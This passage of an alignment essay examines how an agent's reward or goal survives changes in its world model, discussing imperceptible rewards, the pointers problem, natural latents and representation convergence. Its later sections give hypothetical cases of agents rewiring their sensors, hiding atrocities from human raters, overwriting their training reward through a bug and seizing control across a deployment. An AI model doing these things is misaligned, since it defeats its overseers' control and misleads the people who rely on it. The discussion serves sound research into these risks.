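Another limit is that the method preserves only differences that affect what the agent could observe. Suppose there are two sealed boxes that nobody can ever open or test, one containing a diamond and the other a piece of glass. If both models predict the same readings for the two boxes whatever the agent does, φ can swap the boxes without increasing the mismatch.

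### Rewards the agent has to test for

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes that limit part of the definition of reward. Her agent doesn't receive its reward at each step and has to estimate it by experiments, which may use considerable resources. People have goals like this. For example, someone in Dominica might donate money to save a life in Africa and never see the result.

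Letting reward depend on any hidden state would make some problems impossible to learn. Suppose one of two buttons creates a diamond each time the agent presses it, but the agent can't observe anything that reveals which one. An agent that considers the buttons equally likely will still expect 0.5 diamonds per press however much experience it gains, while an agent that knew the right button would get 1.

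Kosoy therefore defines reward on "instrumental states", each of which is a complete set of predictions about what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. Two states that no experiment could tell apart count as the same state. She also requires the reward to be continuous and to average over mixtures. If a state is indistinguishable from a 30% chance of state A and a 70% chance of state B, its reward must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's.

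Kosoy proves that these are exactly the reward functions that some experiment can estimate. For each one, some procedure eventually stops and gives a result that equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. The procedure may destroy what it measures. In her example, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a box, and the machinery wrecks them if the agent opens the shutter to look. Burning a stone to see whether it turns into carbon dioxide would be a similar test for diamond.

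A second theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions, no irreversible mistakes, and experiments whose average length has a fixed upper limit. It also assumes the agent can see which state it is in, but not what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight might see which balls are gold and which are silver, but have to weigh them to learn which metal is heavier.

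A reward defined over instrumental states needs no translation when the agent's ontology changes. The atomic and quantum models both predict what the agent would observe after each action, so every state in either model corresponds to an instrumental state. If diamond is defined as whatever scratches glass, conducts heat well and burns to carbon dioxide, the agent can apply that definition in both models.

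Defining diamond by its observable effects brings the world-state hypothesis closer to the signal hypothesis. Holding a card in front of the camera wouldn't count as making a diamond, because the agent could remove the card and look again. But suppose the agent permanently rewired its inputs so that every future test gave the results a diamond would give. Its predictions would be the same as if the diamond were real, so the reward would be the same too.

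Kosoy discusses a related problem with a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives one special observation forever once it dies, all its deaths are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, whether or not the person survives. Kosoy suggests ways around this, such as giving up the learning guarantee or having the robot rely on an outside advisor.

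Designers who start by defining diamonds in terms of atoms would still have to extend that definition to all instrumental states. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's map would produce a valid reward function of her kind. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension with the shortest description, in which case a simplicity prior would determine what counts as a diamond.

### The pointers problem

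A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers instead of observing directly. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values depend mostly on latent variables. People want others to be happy, which is different from wanting them to look happy. They may also care whether someone who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life, even if they will never find out. Kosoy's definition can't include a concern like this if no experiment the agent could run would provide evidence about that person's life.

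The problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the real world or in another model. Wentworth's example of a failure is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A better model of the world has no ghosts, so this value refers to nothing in it. Trees are different, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Diamond seems to be more like "tree" than "ghost", since diamonds share many properties whatever the underlying physics turns out to be.

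An AI that tries to satisfy human values may therefore predict badly if it uses people's own world model, but a better model may not contain the variables people care about. Relying on people's judgments of the results doesn't solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where mass killings go unreported.

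The choice between μ_dist and μ_prox assumes that the agent's model contains the state its designers care about. That assumption is safe for a number on a magic box but not for human satisfaction. If the model has only a rough counterpart of satisfaction, the agent instead chooses between μ_prox and a hypothesis about that counterpart.

### Concepts that different learners share

One reply is that a better model will probably contain most of the same concepts, because the world's structure leads different learners to them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this claim. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may use different latent variables to explain those parts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

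Take two chips from the same stone, and let Alice's variable be the stone's crystal structure. Her variable has to satisfy two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the crystal structure, the details of one chip tell her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either chip alone is enough to determine the crystal structure.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Bob's variable must satisfy mediation too, so it has to account for everything the chips have in common. That includes the crystal structure, which either chip reveals, so Bob's variable must determine it. The guarantee also requires redundancy because Bob could use the complete state of either chip as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each chip separately.

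The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch. The two medians usually agree, and the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

This is encouraging for diamonds, since a quantum model that explains what the chips have in common must contain enough information to recover their crystal structure. But the theorem doesn't imply that the function from Bob's variable to Alice's is short. If Bob's variable is the complete quantum state of one chip, extracting "diamond" from it could take a long program, which would still make the world-state hypothesis complex. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

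The theorem doesn't help an agent choose between the two explanations of reward either. In the magic-box case, let the two observables be the number on the box and the number in the agent's memory. As long as the camera works, either one reveals the shared number, which accounts for everything they have in common. The shared number is therefore a natural latent, and every learner covered by the theorem can recover it. But the theorem doesn't determine whether reward would follow the box or the memory if the two numbers differed.

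Wentworth and Lorell cite comparisons of neural networks as evidence that learners share concepts in practice. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on images and another on text. In one of their measures, they list the ten other inputs that each network represents most similarly to a given input, then count how many are on both lists.

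Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give wider networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and measured how much similarity remained.

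Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one geometric measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure. More capable models agreed more on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close. The researchers think this refines the hypothesis rather than refutes it.

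Later papers from 2026 disagree on how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement about relations extends beyond local neighborhoods, but is much weaker when the measure requires distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares the criteria used in four studies and identifies which differences between two representations affect each. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises more doubts about convergence. It reports that language models with random weights are more similar to each other than trained ones are, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. It also finds that the similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

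These results make it plausible that a new model would group diamonds together, which would keep the description of diamond fairly short. But they come from comparing separate networks, not one learner's models before and after a change of physics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that convergence could reflect spurious correlations and doesn't establish what a representation is about. Two networks might represent exactly the same similarities between stones while both respond only to how diamonds look.

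### Whether the signal is more stable

De Blanc notes that defining an agent's goal in terms of its inputs avoids ontological crises altogether. The possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics, so an agent like AIXI never has to translate its goal. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal. His point still suggests that the signal hypothesis should survive a change in the agent's beliefs about physics better than the world-state hypothesis.

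This is true only if the signal hypothesis refers to the input itself. "The number on my reward input" keeps its meaning because the agent has that input by construction. But "the charge in that memory cell" refers to a physical object made of atoms, like a diamond, so after the change the agent needs a new bridge rule to find the cell in its quantum model. In the example with invented figures, the signal hypothesis takes the 110-bit lead only if it can refer to the input directly. If it has to define a memory cell in terms of a wavefunction, its description might grow as much as the description of diamond does.

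A change of hardware may affect a signal-based goal more than a change of physics does. De Blanc treats the set of possible inputs as fixed and leaves open what happens if designers replace the agent's sensors. If developers moved the agent to another computer or ran a thousand copies of it, the agent would have to decide which number now counted as its reward, a decision it would not face if its goal were about diamonds.

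For language models, even the word "reward" is ambiguous. Redwood Research distinguishes the reward that training uses to adjust the model's weights from the reward that appears in the developers' logs. The two normally match, but a bug might let the model overwrite the reward used in training while the logged reward stays low because its work fails the tests. A model that wanted the first kind of reward would exploit the bug, while one that wanted a high logged reward would have no reason to.

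There may be no reward of either kind in deployment, so Redwood finds it unclear what a reward-seeker would do. Developers might keep training the model while it is deployed, partly to make it behave reasonably. If they don't, the model might still act as if it were in training.

Acting this way could make sense even if the model thinks training is unlikely. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to a conversation being part of training and cares only about reward. In the other 99% of cases, nothing it does affects its reward, so it ranks its actions as it would if it were certain of being in training. But a weak second goal could change this. If the model gives another goal 2% as much weight as reward, and that goal is at stake in every conversation, the expected stakes are 0.02 for that goal and 0.01 for reward. The model would then follow the second goal whenever the two conflict.

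The model also has to determine which of its actions count toward the same reward. Redwood points out that a model rewarded after one short task has little time to seize control. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, seizing control becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

An agent that holds the world-state hypothesis might believe that its reward is the amount of diamond in the room. It will then expect making diamonds to earn reward even when no computer is calculating one. If it can still see its reward input in deployment, and the input stays at zero while it makes diamonds, it has evidence that its reward never depended on diamonds alone. If developers remove the input, it gets no such evidence and can go on making diamonds.
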